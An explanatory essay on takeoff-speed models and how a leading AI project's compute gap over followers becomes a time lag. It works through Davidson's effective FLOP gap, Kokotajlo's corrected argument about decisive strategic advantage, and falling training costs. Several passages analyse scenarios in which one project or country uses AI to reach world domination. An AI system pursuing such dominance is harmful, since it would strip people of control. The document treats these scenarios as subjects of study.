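# Takeoff speed models and the training-compute gap between leading and following AI projects

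## Takeoff models and the kinds of gap they measure

Takeoff speed models are quantitative forecasts of how fast artificial intelligence (AI) will go from doing a useful part of human cognitive work to doing nearly all of it. Forecasters and economists build them mainly from estimates of how much computation developers use for training, how fast algorithms improve, and how much AI contributes to AI research. Several of these models track only the project with the largest training run in the world, or treat the whole economy as a single unit. But several companies train large AI systems at the same time, and some have far more computing power than others. A forecast for the leading project does not show how far behind the other projects will be when the leader's AI can do nearly all cognitive work.

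### Training compute and effective compute

Training a model means running data through it and adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, to improve its outputs. *Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that OpenAI used about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train GPT-3 in 2020 and about 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, released in 2023. The largest known run it lists is xAI's Grok 4, at roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard last updated in November 2026, the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020.

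Developers pay for this because of *scaling laws*, which are regularities that researchers found by experiment. As training compute goes up, a model's error on its training task goes down smoothly enough that one can fit a curve to small models and estimate how a larger one will do. Each further tenfold increase usually brings a smaller improvement than the last. But a lower error is only loosely tied to what a model can do in the world. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes the two, using "performance" for a quantitative metric, such as the error in predicting the next word of unseen text, and "capabilities" for the problems a model can solve, such as writing working code. Performance rises continuously, while a capability may appear abruptly and is harder to predict.

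Epoch AI's 2024 analysis attributed about two-thirds of a decade's improvement in language models to scale. Better algorithms and better data also matter. They raise *algorithmic efficiency*, which means that a developer needs less compute to reach a given performance. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measures this progress both as falling compute for a fixed capability and as rising capability for a fixed amount of compute.

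Nobody knows well how fast the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls. A much-cited estimate for 2012 to 2023 is about threefold a year. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16- to 60-fold a year for 2023 to 2025, counting only progress towards levels that an earlier model had already reached. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an Epoch AI newsletter essay, gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, but acknowledges that this guess might change from one day to the next.

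Takeoff models fold compute and efficiency into one number:

*effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency, relative to a base year*

If algorithms become ten times as efficient between 2020 and 2025, one FLOP in 2025 counts as ten 2020 FLOP of effective compute. A footnote in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) compares GPT-2 with GPT-4. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on about 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP and GPT-4 on about 2.1 × 10²⁵, roughly 10,000 times as much. Efficiency gains of threefold a year over four years contribute another factor of about 80, so GPT-4 had some 800,000 times the effective compute of GPT-2. If efficiency had improved tenfold a year instead, the second factor would be 10,000 and the product 100 million. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the rate of efficiency gains, which is the number researchers know least about.

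Using a single efficiency multiplier for every project is also a simplification, and it fits poorly when the projects differ in size. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models of two designs, the older LSTM and the transformer that replaced it. The LSTM needed 7.9 times the transformer's compute to reach a loose error target and 29 times its compute to reach a stricter one. The same invention therefore gives a larger efficiency gain to a developer who trains at a larger scale. The largest transformer in these scaling runs had only about 29 million parameters, so estimating the gain at today's scale requires a long extrapolation.

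The lead in effective compute also depends on the baseline. Suppose a large and a small project use the same transformer. If the baseline is the LSTM, the large project has the bigger multiplier, so its lead in effective compute exceeds its lead in raw compute. The two leads are equal if the baseline is the shared transformer, because both multipliers are then one. Gundlach and colleagues report that measured growth in efficiency depends on the baseline too. In one sequence of models, efficiency grows about 63% a year relative to an LSTM but does not grow relative to an ordinary transformer. The examples below use the shared transformer as the baseline.

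### Takeoff speed and timelines

A *timeline* gives the year in which AI reaches some level. *Takeoff speed* is about the time between two levels, and both must be specified, because people who choose different levels can quote very different takeoff times without disagreeing. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom measured from human-level AI to AI far beyond it. Tom Davidson's 2023 report for the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, uses earlier start and end points. For Davidson, takeoff begins when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, with each task weighted by its economic value in 2020, and ends when AI could readily automate every task. He thinks this will take about three years, and that the takeoff Bostrom described will take less than one.

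"Readily" in this definition means that an organisation would find it profitable to rearrange its work around the AI, and could do so within a year if it made that a priority. "Automate", unlike "perform", also requires enough computing power to run the number of copies needed to replace the people now doing the task. The definition does not require anyone to deploy the AI.

Davidson acknowledges that the 20% starting point is fairly arbitrary. One or two isolated successes, such as self-driving cars, could be enough to reach 5%, and by 50% the world may already look very different. At 20% the stakes are large but not yet overwhelming. World output is about $100 trillion a year and roughly half goes to labour, so a fifth of that labour is worth around $10 trillion.

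Davidson's simulation produces a date for full automation and a takeoff speed as separate results. In his main set of runs, which used inputs from 2023, the median year for full automation was 2043 and the median takeoff lasted 2.9 years. When he lowered his median estimate of the compute needed for full automation by five orders of magnitude, the median date moved earlier, to about 2034, and the median takeoff shortened to 1.7 years.

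A slower takeoff need not delay full automation. Suppose that full automation requires a fixed 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, Davidson's best guess, and that 20% automation requires 10³². If 20% automation instead required only 10³⁰, partly useful AI would arrive earlier and begin to speed up research and raise investment earlier, so the world would also reach 10³⁶ sooner. Takeoff would still be slower, because its start would move earlier by more than its end.

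### A gap between levels and a gap between projects

Davidson calls the distance that shifted in that example the *effective FLOP gap*. It is the effective compute needed for AI that can perform all cognitive tasks, divided by the amount needed for AI that can perform 20% of them. His best guess is four orders of magnitude, or a factor of 10,000, and he considers anything from one to eight orders of magnitude plausible.

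The evidence for this estimate is thin. GPT-3 took about 300 times the training compute of GPT-2, and Davidson guesses that two more jumps of that size might cover the distance, which would be about five orders of magnitude. Comparisons of brain size and ability in humans and other animals suggest about two. The estimate of four orders of magnitude is a judgement between these two figures.

The *compute gap*, written *R*, is the leader's training compute divided by a follower's. It is easy to confuse with the effective FLOP gap because both are ratios of compute and are often given in orders of magnitude. The effective FLOP gap is a distance that is the same for every project that covers it, while *R* is how far apart two projects are along that distance.

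How much a tenfold compute lead matters depends on the size of the effective FLOP gap. Davidson models only the largest training run in the world, so this comparison is arithmetic on his figures, not his own result. If the leader has ten times the follower's compute and both use the same algorithms, the follower is at 10³⁵ effective FLOP when the leader finishes takeoff at 10³⁶. With an effective FLOP gap of four orders of magnitude, the follower has by then crossed three of them and is deep into its own takeoff. With a gap of only one order of magnitude, which Davidson does not rule out, the follower is just reaching the 20% level.

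### Three measures of a lead

A lead can be stated as a compute ratio, a lag in time, or a difference in performance. A bigger lead on one measure isn't necessarily a bigger lead on the others, though people talk as if it were. A hypothetical pair of projects shows why.

Projects A and B use the same algorithms, and A has more compute. On some test, the error rate halves with every tenfold increase in effective compute. The *lag* is the time B needs to reach the level A has now, so it depends on how quickly B's effective compute is growing.

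| | First date | Some years later |
|---|---|---|
| A's training compute divided by B's (*R*) | 10 | 30 |
| Growth of B's effective compute | 10-fold a year | 100-fold a year |
| Lag | 12 months | about 9 months |
| Error rate of B | 40% | 5% |
| Error rate of A | 20% | 1.8% |
| Difference in error rate | 20 points | 3.2 points |

The compute gap has tripled, yet B is now closer behind in time, because it closes a thirtyfold gap faster than it used to close a tenfold one. Fivefold growth in compute and a twentyfold gain in efficiency would produce the hundredfold growth, and twenty is within MIRI's range. The difference on the test has shrunk from 20 points to about 3, but A made half as many errors as B at the first date and only 36% as many at the second. A customer who cares about the number of failures would therefore find that A has pulled further ahead.

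Which measure is most useful depends on who is using it. A government that wants to know how long it has before a dangerous capability spreads needs the lag. A trading firm needs the difference in performance because, as Pilz and colleagues note, a slight advantage can be worth a great deal in a contest that the better model wins.

Published lags are also measured in two ways. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, trail closed models by six to seven months in cyber capabilities. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the score that the best closed models had reached that much earlier. This lag is the time since the leaders were at the follower's present level, whereas the lag in the table is the time until the follower reaches the leader's present level. The two are equal if the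 follower repeats the leader's recent pace, and differ if it moves faster or slower.

### What depends on the size of the lead

The gap matters in practice because it affects how long a new capability stays with one developer. Pilz and colleagues expect the largest investors in compute to discover most new capabilities first, including dangerous ones, and smaller developers to reproduce them as training gets cheaper. Defences would need to be built after a capability is discovered and before it spreads to careless or malicious users. A lag of three years would leave time for much of that work, but three months would be too short.

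Takeoff speed also affects whether one project goes through takeoff alone. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading-group summary of Bostrom's chapter on the subject, explains his reasoning. Leading technology projects in the past were typically a few months to a few years ahead of the next, so if takeoff is quicker than that, the first project may finish before the second begins. Davidson's simulations, compared with the lag for open-weight models, make it look more likely that more than one project would be going through takeoff at once. Takeoff lasts at least 0.8 years in nine out of ten of his runs, which is longer than the lag of six or seven months. The comparison is rough because that lag comes from one field of capability and may not hold throughout takeoff.

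Bostrom points out that if progress accelerates during takeoff, a project that starts just behind the leader can still be far inferior when the leader reaches superintelligence. The leader might then hold what he calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for complete world domination. In a reply that Grace published alongside the summary, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argues that new technologies usually spread, and that a small group loses its lead because the rest of the world does more research than it can. He estimates that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everyone else, which he finds conceivable but unlikely.

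In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) argued that even a gradual takeoff, like the Industrial Revolution run 10 to 100 times faster, carries at least a 30% chance that a single project could gain a decisive strategic advantage. He later added a note saying that the argument contained a big mistake, so the 30% deserves little weight. Bostrom and Christiano disagree less than they appear to, since Christiano accepts that a very fast and surprising change in capability could give one group the advantage, but doubts that the change will be so abrupt. Grace adds that one project may also build a large lead without a sudden jump, by growing faster than its rivals for years.

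## Turning a compute gap into a time lag

To convert a compute gap into a lag, one needs to know how fast the follower's effective compute is growing. Suppose that two projects use the same algorithms, so that the ratio of their effective compute is just *R*, and that both grow at the same continuous rate *g* a year. If the follower has effective compute *F* today, it will have *F* × e^(gt) after *t* years. The leader has *R* × *F* today. The follower reaches that level when e^(gt) equals *R*, and taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives

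*lag = ln(R) / g*

The rate *g* is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor. If effective compute grows 13.5-fold a year, *g* is about 2.6. For a tenfold gap, ln(*R*) is about 2.3, so the lag is 2.3 / 2.6 = 0.88 years, or about 11 months.

The figure of 13.5 is the product of two annual growth factors, 4.5 for training compute and 3 for algorithmic efficiency. Epoch AI estimated that training compute grew four- to fivefold a year up to May 2024, and 4.5 is the middle of that range. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post revised in February 2026, lists three estimates of efficiency growth, all between about three- and fourfold a year, though the estimates for recent years in the previous section are much higher. The table shows the lag in months for several gaps and growth rates.

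| Growth of effective compute | Threefold gap | Tenfold gap | Hundredfold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold a year | 12 | 25 | 50 |
| 13.5-fold a year | 5 | 11 | 21 |
| 45-fold a year | 3 | 7 | 15 |
| 1,000-fold a year | 2 | 4 | 8 |

The first row shows roughly what would happen if training budgets stopped growing and only algorithms improved. The third row keeps compute growth at 4.5-fold and uses Epoch AI's best guess for efficiency growth, which is tenfold. Growth of 1,000-fold a year is far outside past experience, but some forecasters expect even faster growth once AI systems do the research. *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, gives a median forecast of about six orders of magnitude of growth in the first year. At that pace, a tenfold gap is a lag of two months.

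Because the lag depends on the logarithm of *R*, a hundredfold gap takes only twice as long to cross as a tenfold one. If the true gap is twentyfold and not tenfold, this adds three months to the lag at 13.5-fold growth. A tenfold compute gap would produce the same longer lag if the leader's algorithms were also twice as efficient. Errors in the growth rate matter more than errors in *R*. Replacing threefold efficiency growth with the top of MIRI's range, 60-fold, cuts the lag from 11 months to 5.

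For a fixed compute gap, a faster takeoff shortens the lag and a slowdown lengthens it. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that investors will probably prefer to raise compute in tenfold steps and look at the returns after each one, and that the steps will take longer as projects get bigger. If a tenfold step takes three years instead of 18 months, while algorithms still improve threefold a year, the lag for a tenfold gap rises from 10 or 11 months to about 15.

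### When the projects grow at different rates

Nobody has shown that training compute grows at the same rate across leading developers. Epoch AI estimated that the compute used to train each company's largest models grew fivefold a year at OpenAI and Google DeepMind and sevenfold a year at Meta. The 90% intervals are wide, from three- to tenfold for OpenAI and from five- to tenfold for Meta, so the three companies may have been growing at the same rate or at different rates.

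Let the leader grow at rate *gL* and the follower at *gF*, and let *R0* be the gap at the start. After *t* years the logarithm of the gap is ln(*R0*) + (*gL* − *gF*) × *t*. The follower has to cover that distance at its own speed, so

*lag = t(gL/gF − 1) + ln(R0)/gF*

Measured lags often look back to when the leader was at the follower's level, as Epoch AI's figure for open-weight models does. The leader covered that distance, so one divides by the leader's rate:

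*look-back lag = t(1 − gF/gL) + ln(R0)/gL*

The last term in the second formula is the head start, the time the leader took to build the original gap. The first term is the time the follower has lost since then. In *t* years the follower makes as much progress as the leader makes in *t* × *gF*/*gL* years, so it falls behind by the difference between the two periods. If it grows at half the leader's rate, it falls another six months behind every year.

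In one example, the leader starts with ten times the follower's compute. The leader's compute grows sevenfold a year and the follower's grows fivefold, while efficiency triples each year for both projects. Over three years, the compute gap grows from tenfold to about 27-fold, the look-back lag from 9 months to 13, and the forward lag from 10 months to 15.

If the leader keeps growing faster than the follower, both lags grow without limit, however small the difference in growth rates. The look-back lag grows by at most one year per year, reaching that rate if the follower stops growing altogether. The forward lag is then infinite, because the follower never reaches the leader's current compute. If the follower grows faster, it catches up after ln(*R0*) / (*gF* − *gL*) years. With the growth rates in the example swapped, that takes just under seven years, which is a long time for a difference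 in growth rates to last in this industry.

### Delays that the formula leaves out

These formulas leave out the time needed to turn compute into a finished model. Epoch AI uses *lead time* for the period from planning a model to deploying it, which includes the training run and the testing and preparation before release. If both projects take equally long, this time doesn't affect the lag, because each finishes its model the same number of months after it has the compute. If the follower needs two months longer to train and test, its lag at 13.5-fold growth rises from 11 months to 13.

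Those two months are about a sixth of the total, but at 1,000-fold growth they would be a third of a six-month lag. A faster takeoff shortens the part of the lag that comes from the compute gap, but it does not shorten the delays except where AI also speeds up the training and testing.

Release dates can also mislead. If the leader keeps a model in-house for five months and the follower releases its own as soon as it is ready, a real lag of 11 months looks like six to the public. A follower that learns how to build its next model by studying the leader's has to wait for the release, study the model, and then train its own. Its lag is at least the sum of those delays, however fast its effective compute grows.

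### Kokotajlo's argument and his mistake

If progress speeds up for everyone, a fixed compute gap gives the leader a shorter and shorter lead in time. Kokotajlo's 2019 argument for a decisive strategic advantage was wrong about a closely related point.

He claimed that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest nation could have conquered the entire world of 30 years earlier. For instance, the best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, after iron-hulled steamships arrived. If takeoff runs 10 to 100 times faster than the Industrial Revolution, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should give as much advantage as a 30-year lead did then. Leads of that length are fairly common in technology, so one AI project might gain such a lead and keep it.

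Kokotajlo used a toy model to show how a project could keep its lead without out-researching the rest of the world. Each project chooses whether to publish or hoard the ideas it discovers, and can use its own hoard plus everything public. The project with the biggest hoard therefore has the most ideas to work with, even if the others together discover far more. If having more ideas also makes research faster, its lead over the second project widens. He didn't expect leaks to undo this, because people would still be spying at human speed. He noted that the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb.

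One figure in Kokotajlo's post is questionable. In his illustrative scenario, the leader's one-year lead shrinks to six months, which he equates with 15 to 150 years of Industrial Revolution progress. That requires progress to be 30 to 300 times faster than it was then, but elsewhere he assumes 10 to 100 times. At that rate, six months equals 5 to 50 years, which passes his own 30-year mark only near the top of the range.

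He found the more serious error himself. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), where DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage, he wrote that he had confused a lead in hoarded ideas with a lead in clock time. When everyone innovates ten times faster, a project needs ten times as many hoarded ideas to stay the same number of years ahead. His toy model showed that the lead in ideas would grow, but his conclusion depended on the lead in years lasting.

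Suppose first that every project keeps all its ideas to itself and makes progress in proportion to the ideas it has. Kokotajlo compares this to two identical cars accelerating up a ramp onto a highway, one three seconds behind the other. If they accelerate at 4 metres per second squared, they are 18 metres apart when the second car sets off and 102 metres apart seven seconds later, but the second car still passes every lamp post three seconds after the first. Similarly, if a leader with 200 ideas and a follower with 100 both double their stock every year, then after three years they have 1,600 and 800. The lead has grown from 100 ideas to 800, but the follower is still exactly one year behind. The equal-growth formula applies again, with a constant ratio and a constant lag.

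Now suppose that only 10% of the leader's new ideas come from its own researchers, and the other 90% are public discoveries that the follower gets too. In Kokotajlo's analogy, most of the first car's acceleration comes from a strong wind that pushes both cars equally. The first car's lead grows slightly in distance but becomes much shorter in time.

Faster research can sharply shorten the leader's time lead even while its lead in ideas grows. In a hypothetical example, two projects each receive 90 public ideas a year. The leader adds 10 of its own and the follower adds 9. The leader starts 100 ideas ahead, which takes the follower about a year to make up. All research then speeds up tenfold, so both projects receive 900 public ideas a year, and the leader adds 100 while the follower adds 90. After a year at this pace, the leader is 110 ideas ahead, but the follower now gains 990 a year and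 can cover that distance in about six weeks. The leader would need a lead of 990 ideas to be a full year ahead again, and its lead grows by only 10 a year.

Kokotajlo had listed forces that might lengthen a lead, such as the talent and money that a known leader attracts. He concluded that these forces would have to be very strong to overcome this effect. For a project that produces only a small share of overall progress, he wrote, keeping a three-year lead through a soft takeoff is almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to 30 years would have been in the twentieth century. When one reader thought the post's core claim had survived, Kokotajlo replied that the corrected argument led to "something close to the opposite conclusion".

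### Progress that each project makes alone

The lag shrinks in the second case because the acceleration comes from outside and reaches both projects at once. When each project speeds up only through its own progress, the lag can stay fixed while the compute gap explodes. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, has an equation of this sort for national output:

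*Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − k × Y0 × t)*

*Y0* is output at the start and *k* is a constant that sets the speed of growth. Under this equation, the country with the larger output always grows faster, so the ratio between two countries' outputs widens. If both grew exponentially at the same steady rate, the ratio would stay constant.

The same equation gives the lag. Suppose the leader starts with an output of 2 and the follower with 1, and *k* is 0.1 with time in years. After four years the leader has reached 10 and the follower about 1.7, so the ratio has grown from 2 to 6. At 4.9 years the ratio is 51. Yet the follower still reaches every level exactly five years after the leader did. The leader's output becomes infinite at year five, so the equation can only hold until some limit takes over. It also applies to countries that neither trade nor copy each other's technology. Forethought considers copying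 the strongest objection to the argument, and in Kokotajlo's analogy copying is part of the wind.

Unlike ideas, compute can't leak. Two projects that share every algorithm can still have a tenfold compute gap, and Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* suggests that borrowed ideas are unlikely to make up for a gap that large. Sharing ideas speeds up the growth of the follower's effective compute, which shortens the lag but doesn't change *R*.

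### Whether a shorter lag means a weaker leader

One commenter on Kokotajlo's review asked whether gaining a decisive advantage would depend on the lead in ideas rather than clock time. Kokotajlo replied "Maybe" and called his own model "a bit janky". He added that it would help to have historical data on whether the lead needed for dominance, measured in years, has fallen as fast as the output of ideas has risen.

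The objection is correct but incomplete. In the example with shared ideas, the time lag fell from a year to six weeks while the leader's lead grew from 100 ideas to 110. If strength depends on ideas, the leader became slightly stronger, but the threshold for dominance must then be measured in ideas too. Thirty years of progress at the old pace is 3,000 ideas, and the leader is only 110 ahead. It was not dominant before the speed-up, and its position has hardly changed since.

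On this view, the outcome depends on how much of the leader's progress is its own. Kokotajlo guessed in the review that if 30% of strategically relevant research took place in one company at the start of a takeoff lasting several years, that would probably be enough. We can test this roughly with the invented example. The 100-idea starting lead and the follower's 9 ideas a year stay the same, and the leader's own share before the speed-up is either 10 or 30 of its 100 yearly ideas. The table shows how many years the leader's lead takes to reach 3,000 ideas.

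| Leader's own share of its new ideas | Research 10 times faster | Research 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 290 years | 29 years |
| 30% | 14 years | 1.4 years |

The 30% guess holds at the fast end of Kokotajlo's range but not at the slow end. A leader that finds only a tenth of its ideas itself falls short at both ends. The arithmetic leaves out any tendency for a bigger stock of ideas to speed up research, which would favour the leader.

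Kokotajlo returned to the question in 2025, in an online discussion with Davidson about Davidson's essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* He argued that if everything moves 100 times faster, a six-month lead is like a 50-year lead in military technology. Davidson estimated that in a very fast takeoff driven by software, six months might amount to six orders of magnitude of effective compute, perhaps equivalent to 1,000 times as many researchers who also think four times faster and are much smarter.

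Both estimates assume a six-month lag and calculate the gap from it. If we start from a tenfold gap instead, the leader is only one month ahead when growth is six orders of magnitude in six months. At 13.5-fold annual growth, a six-month lag corresponds to a gap of less than fourfold. For that lag to last into the faster takeoff, the gap would have to grow to a millionfold. That could happen if the leader's own AI drives its acceleration and little of the benefit reaches the follower.

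Davidson and Kokotajlo disagreed at first about how much AI would speed up copying a technology. Davidson saw no reason why copying should speed up less than inventing. Kokotajlo answered that people reverse-engineering a rival's product would still work at human speed, but accepted that copying might become almost 100 times faster if the follower had similarly capable AI. Davidson agreed that a country relying on AI six months behind could plausibly be too slow to catch up by copying, at least until the leader's software gains ran out.

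A leader needs calendar time to use even a very large lead in ideas. Kokotajlo gives the example of a small country that reaches superintelligence six months before anyone else. The country spends those months converting factories and buying raw materials, and he accepts that it must eventually turn its economic lead into control of territory, or the rest of the world will catch up. A leader only one month ahead would have to do all this much faster, however many ideas it had.

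## How falling training costs let followers catch up

A follower can reach the leader's present level without raising its budget, because training a model to a given level of performance gets cheaper every year. In 2017 it cost more than $1,000 to train a program that could correctly classify 93% of the pictures in ImageNet, a standard image test. By 2021 it cost $5. Pilz and colleagues, who cite these figures, give a similar example for language models. GPT-3 cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million in cloud computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match its performance for a tenth of the price.

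### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz and colleagues describe performance as a function of investment, in two steps. A developer spends *i* dollars, which buy *b* operations at the current price of hardware. Those operations produce a model with performance *p*, which depends on how good the algorithms are. If *fh* stands for hardware price-performance and *fa* for algorithmic efficiency, then

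*b = fh(i)* and *p = fa(b)*, so *p = fa(fh(i))*

Both functions improve over time, so a given level of performance gets cheaper and more developers can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the *access effect*. A given budget also buys better performance, which they call the *performance effect*. The leader benefits from the performance effect too, so cheaper training lets a follower reach the leader's old level but doesn't by itself let it overtake.

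The price-performance of machine-learning chips has doubled about every two years, or 1.4-fold a year. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) found that better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given performance about every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain each year. Together these make training about four times cheaper every year. At that rate, a follower with a fixed budget closes a tenfold gap in about 20 months. Better chips alone would take more than six years, so most of the catching up comes from algorithms.

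Pilz and colleagues describe how "Capability X" spreads through three groups. Large compute investors try to advance the frontier. Secondary actors, such as companies that build AI into their products, spend a good deal on training but don't try to lead. Compute-limited actors are individuals, academics and small collaborations. The paper's diagrams are not meant to show real speeds, so this example uses invented budgets of $100 million, $10 million and $100,000 for the three groups, respectively. A model with Capability X costs $400 million to train at the start, and the cost falls fourfold a year.

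| Time from start | Cost of Capability X | Who can afford it | Large investor's effective compute, as a multiple of what X needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $400 million | Nobody | 0.25 |
| 1 year | $100 million | Large investor | 1 |
| 2 years 8 months | $10 million | Secondary actor too | 10 |
| 6 years | $100,000 | Individual too | 1,000 |

The secondary actor gets Capability X 20 months after the large investor, and the individual gets it after five years. But the large investor is still just as far ahead of both. By the time an individual can train a model with Capability X, the large investor can afford a thousand times the effective compute needed to train that model.

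Pilz and colleagues expect most new capabilities to appear first at the largest investors, though they allow for exceptions in specialised fields. AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, took about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, three orders of magnitude less than GPT-3 in the same year. Some dangerous capabilities could first appear in specialised models that need similarly little compute to train.

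### Changing the assumptions

In this example, every developer keeps its budget constant, gets each improvement at the same time as the others, and uses only models it has trained itself. Pilz and colleagues make the same simplifications in the shorter version of their paper, which appeared at the AAAI conference in 2025. They note that in practice the leaders raise their spending faster than others and develop some improvements they don't share.

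GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million, about 22 times as much as GPT-3 three years earlier. If the leader's budget grows that fast while the follower's stays the same, a tenfold gap becomes more than 200-fold after three years. The follower would then need almost four years, instead of 20 months, to reach the leader's level. If the leader only doubles its spending every two years, the gap grows to 28-fold and the lag to 29 months. The follower still reaches the leader's starting level in 20 months, but extra spending puts the leader further ahead by then.

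Secrecy delays the follower. OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019, but almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Unpublished knowledge spreads only when it leaks, when employees change companies, or when someone else makes the same discovery. If the follower learns of every advance a year late, the lag for a tenfold gap rises from 20 months to 29. It rises by less than a year because chips keep getting cheaper while the follower waits. Some leaders also design their own chips, which may give them more compute per dollar than a follower can buy.

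A performance ceiling helps followers catch up. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a developer with ten times the budget can't build a noticeably better one. As costs keep falling, followers reach the same ceiling one after another. If Capability X were all that an application needed, the large investor in the table would lose its advantage over the secondary actor after 20 months.

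The task may also set the ceiling. An app that recognises a fixed set of spoken commands gains nothing from recognising rare words more accurately. Pilz and colleagues cite research from 2017 suggesting that most applications were then far from any technical limit. They add that a leader could keep its customers even after losing its advantage, for instance if its AI is part of other products those customers already use.

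### How fast algorithms improve

The 20-month lag depends on algorithms improving 2.8-fold a year. Ho and colleagues estimated this rate from the results of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, using measures of how well each predicted text from Wikipedia and from the Penn Treebank, an older collection of text. They fitted a scaling law in which each parameter and each piece of training data counts for more every year. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time, which is how long it takes for the compute needed to reach a given performance to fall by half, runs from about 5 to 14 months. Newer estimates of the yearly improvement are much higher than 2.8-fold.

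Epoch AI's estimate covers only pre-training, the main stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out post-training, which turns the model into an assistant or teaches it to reason at length. The method also assumes that all developers have equally good algorithms at any one time, a statistical weakness that Epoch AI acknowledges. The researcher Parker Whitfill argues that this assumption could make the estimate too high or too low, and that the true rate might be as much as nine times slower.

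*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* combines scores from 38 tests into a single capability score, and relates it to training compute:

*capability = k × ln(training compute) + b*

Here *k* is how much capability rises with compute, and *b* is the quality of the algorithms. To estimate *k*, the researchers compared models of different sizes within three of Meta's Llama families, because models in one family share algorithms and data. Their estimates of *k* averaged 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

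This result is sensitive to *k*. Estimating *k* from the Llama 2 family gives a fourfold annual gain, while using Llama 3.1 gives a twentyfold gain. The Llama 3.1 figure is higher because extra compute added less capability in those models, so better algorithms have to account for more of the progress. The full range is 1- to 50-fold. The estimates of *k* are based on only 12 models, and the researchers are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result.

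MIRI used a simpler method. For each level on a different capability index, it found the models that set a new record for the least training compute and drew a line through them. On the median line, the compute needed falls 16-fold a year, and the weighted average is about 60-fold. The lines range from 2-fold to 30,000-fold, and some pass through only two or three models. MIRI's overall guess, taking other evidence into account, is 20-fold a year. As a check, it compared two Qwen models. The second came out seven and a half months after the first, scored higher, and took about a tenth of the compute, which is roughly a 40-fold drop per year.

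The next table gives the lag for a tenfold gap if the follower's budget is fixed and hardware improves 1.4-fold a year.

| Estimate | Yearly gain from algorithms | Lag | Lag across the stated range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 2.8-fold | 20 months | 14 to 29 months |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6-fold | 13 months | 6 to 80 months |
| MIRI, median | 16-fold | 9 months | – |
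| MIRI, weighted average | 60-fold | 6 months | – |
| MIRI, overall guess | 20-fold | 8 months | 5 to 27 months |

The ranges aren't directly comparable because MIRI's is an 80% interval and the others are wider. The 80 months in the second row applies if algorithms don't improve at all and the follower has to wait for cheaper chips.

The estimates disagree partly because they count different things. MIRI's estimate covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes gains from post-training, so its rate should be higher than one for pre-training alone. It also includes models trained on the outputs of stronger ones, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* leaves out of its main estimate. The results also depend on the performance target, as Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains for image classifiers. An old design can reach an easy target with a bit more compute, which makes better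 algorithms look unimportant, but it might need an enormous amount to reach a hard one, and then algorithms seem to explain almost all the progress.

The highest figures are probably too high if the goal is real-world usefulness rather than test scores. A commenter on MIRI's post objected that developers increasingly tune their models to the tests, and that reasoning models need less training compute because they use more to answer each question. The commenter still expected the compute needed for one high score to fall about 13-fold in the following year, while MIRI forecast a 20-fold fall. At 13-fold, the lag is still under ten months. A follower that only wants to match the leader's test scores can therefore expect to need less than the 20 months implied by the older estimate.

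### Why catching up can be faster than leading

MIRI measured *catch-up progress*, the fall in the compute needed to do something an existing model can already do. *Frontier progress* is the improvement that better algorithms bring to the best capability anyone can reach with a given amount of compute. It is harder to measure because one has to estimate what developers could have done with the older algorithms and far more compute than they used.

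Catching up can be easier than leading because the follower knows that the target is within reach and often has some idea of how the leader got there. It can also use existing models to generate training data, and the usual count of training compute leaves out what went into those models. These advantages fade as the follower catches up, since they give little help to a developer already at the frontier. Epoch AI points out that training on a stronger model's outputs makes a known capability cheaper but does not create new ones.

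Suppose the leader's budget is fixed and its effective compute grows fourfold a year. A follower with a tenth of the budget, catching up at MIRI's median rate, is about nine months behind. In that time, the leader's effective compute grows roughly 2.8-fold. The follower's model is therefore about as good as one the leader could train with a little over a third of its compute, although the follower used only a tenth.

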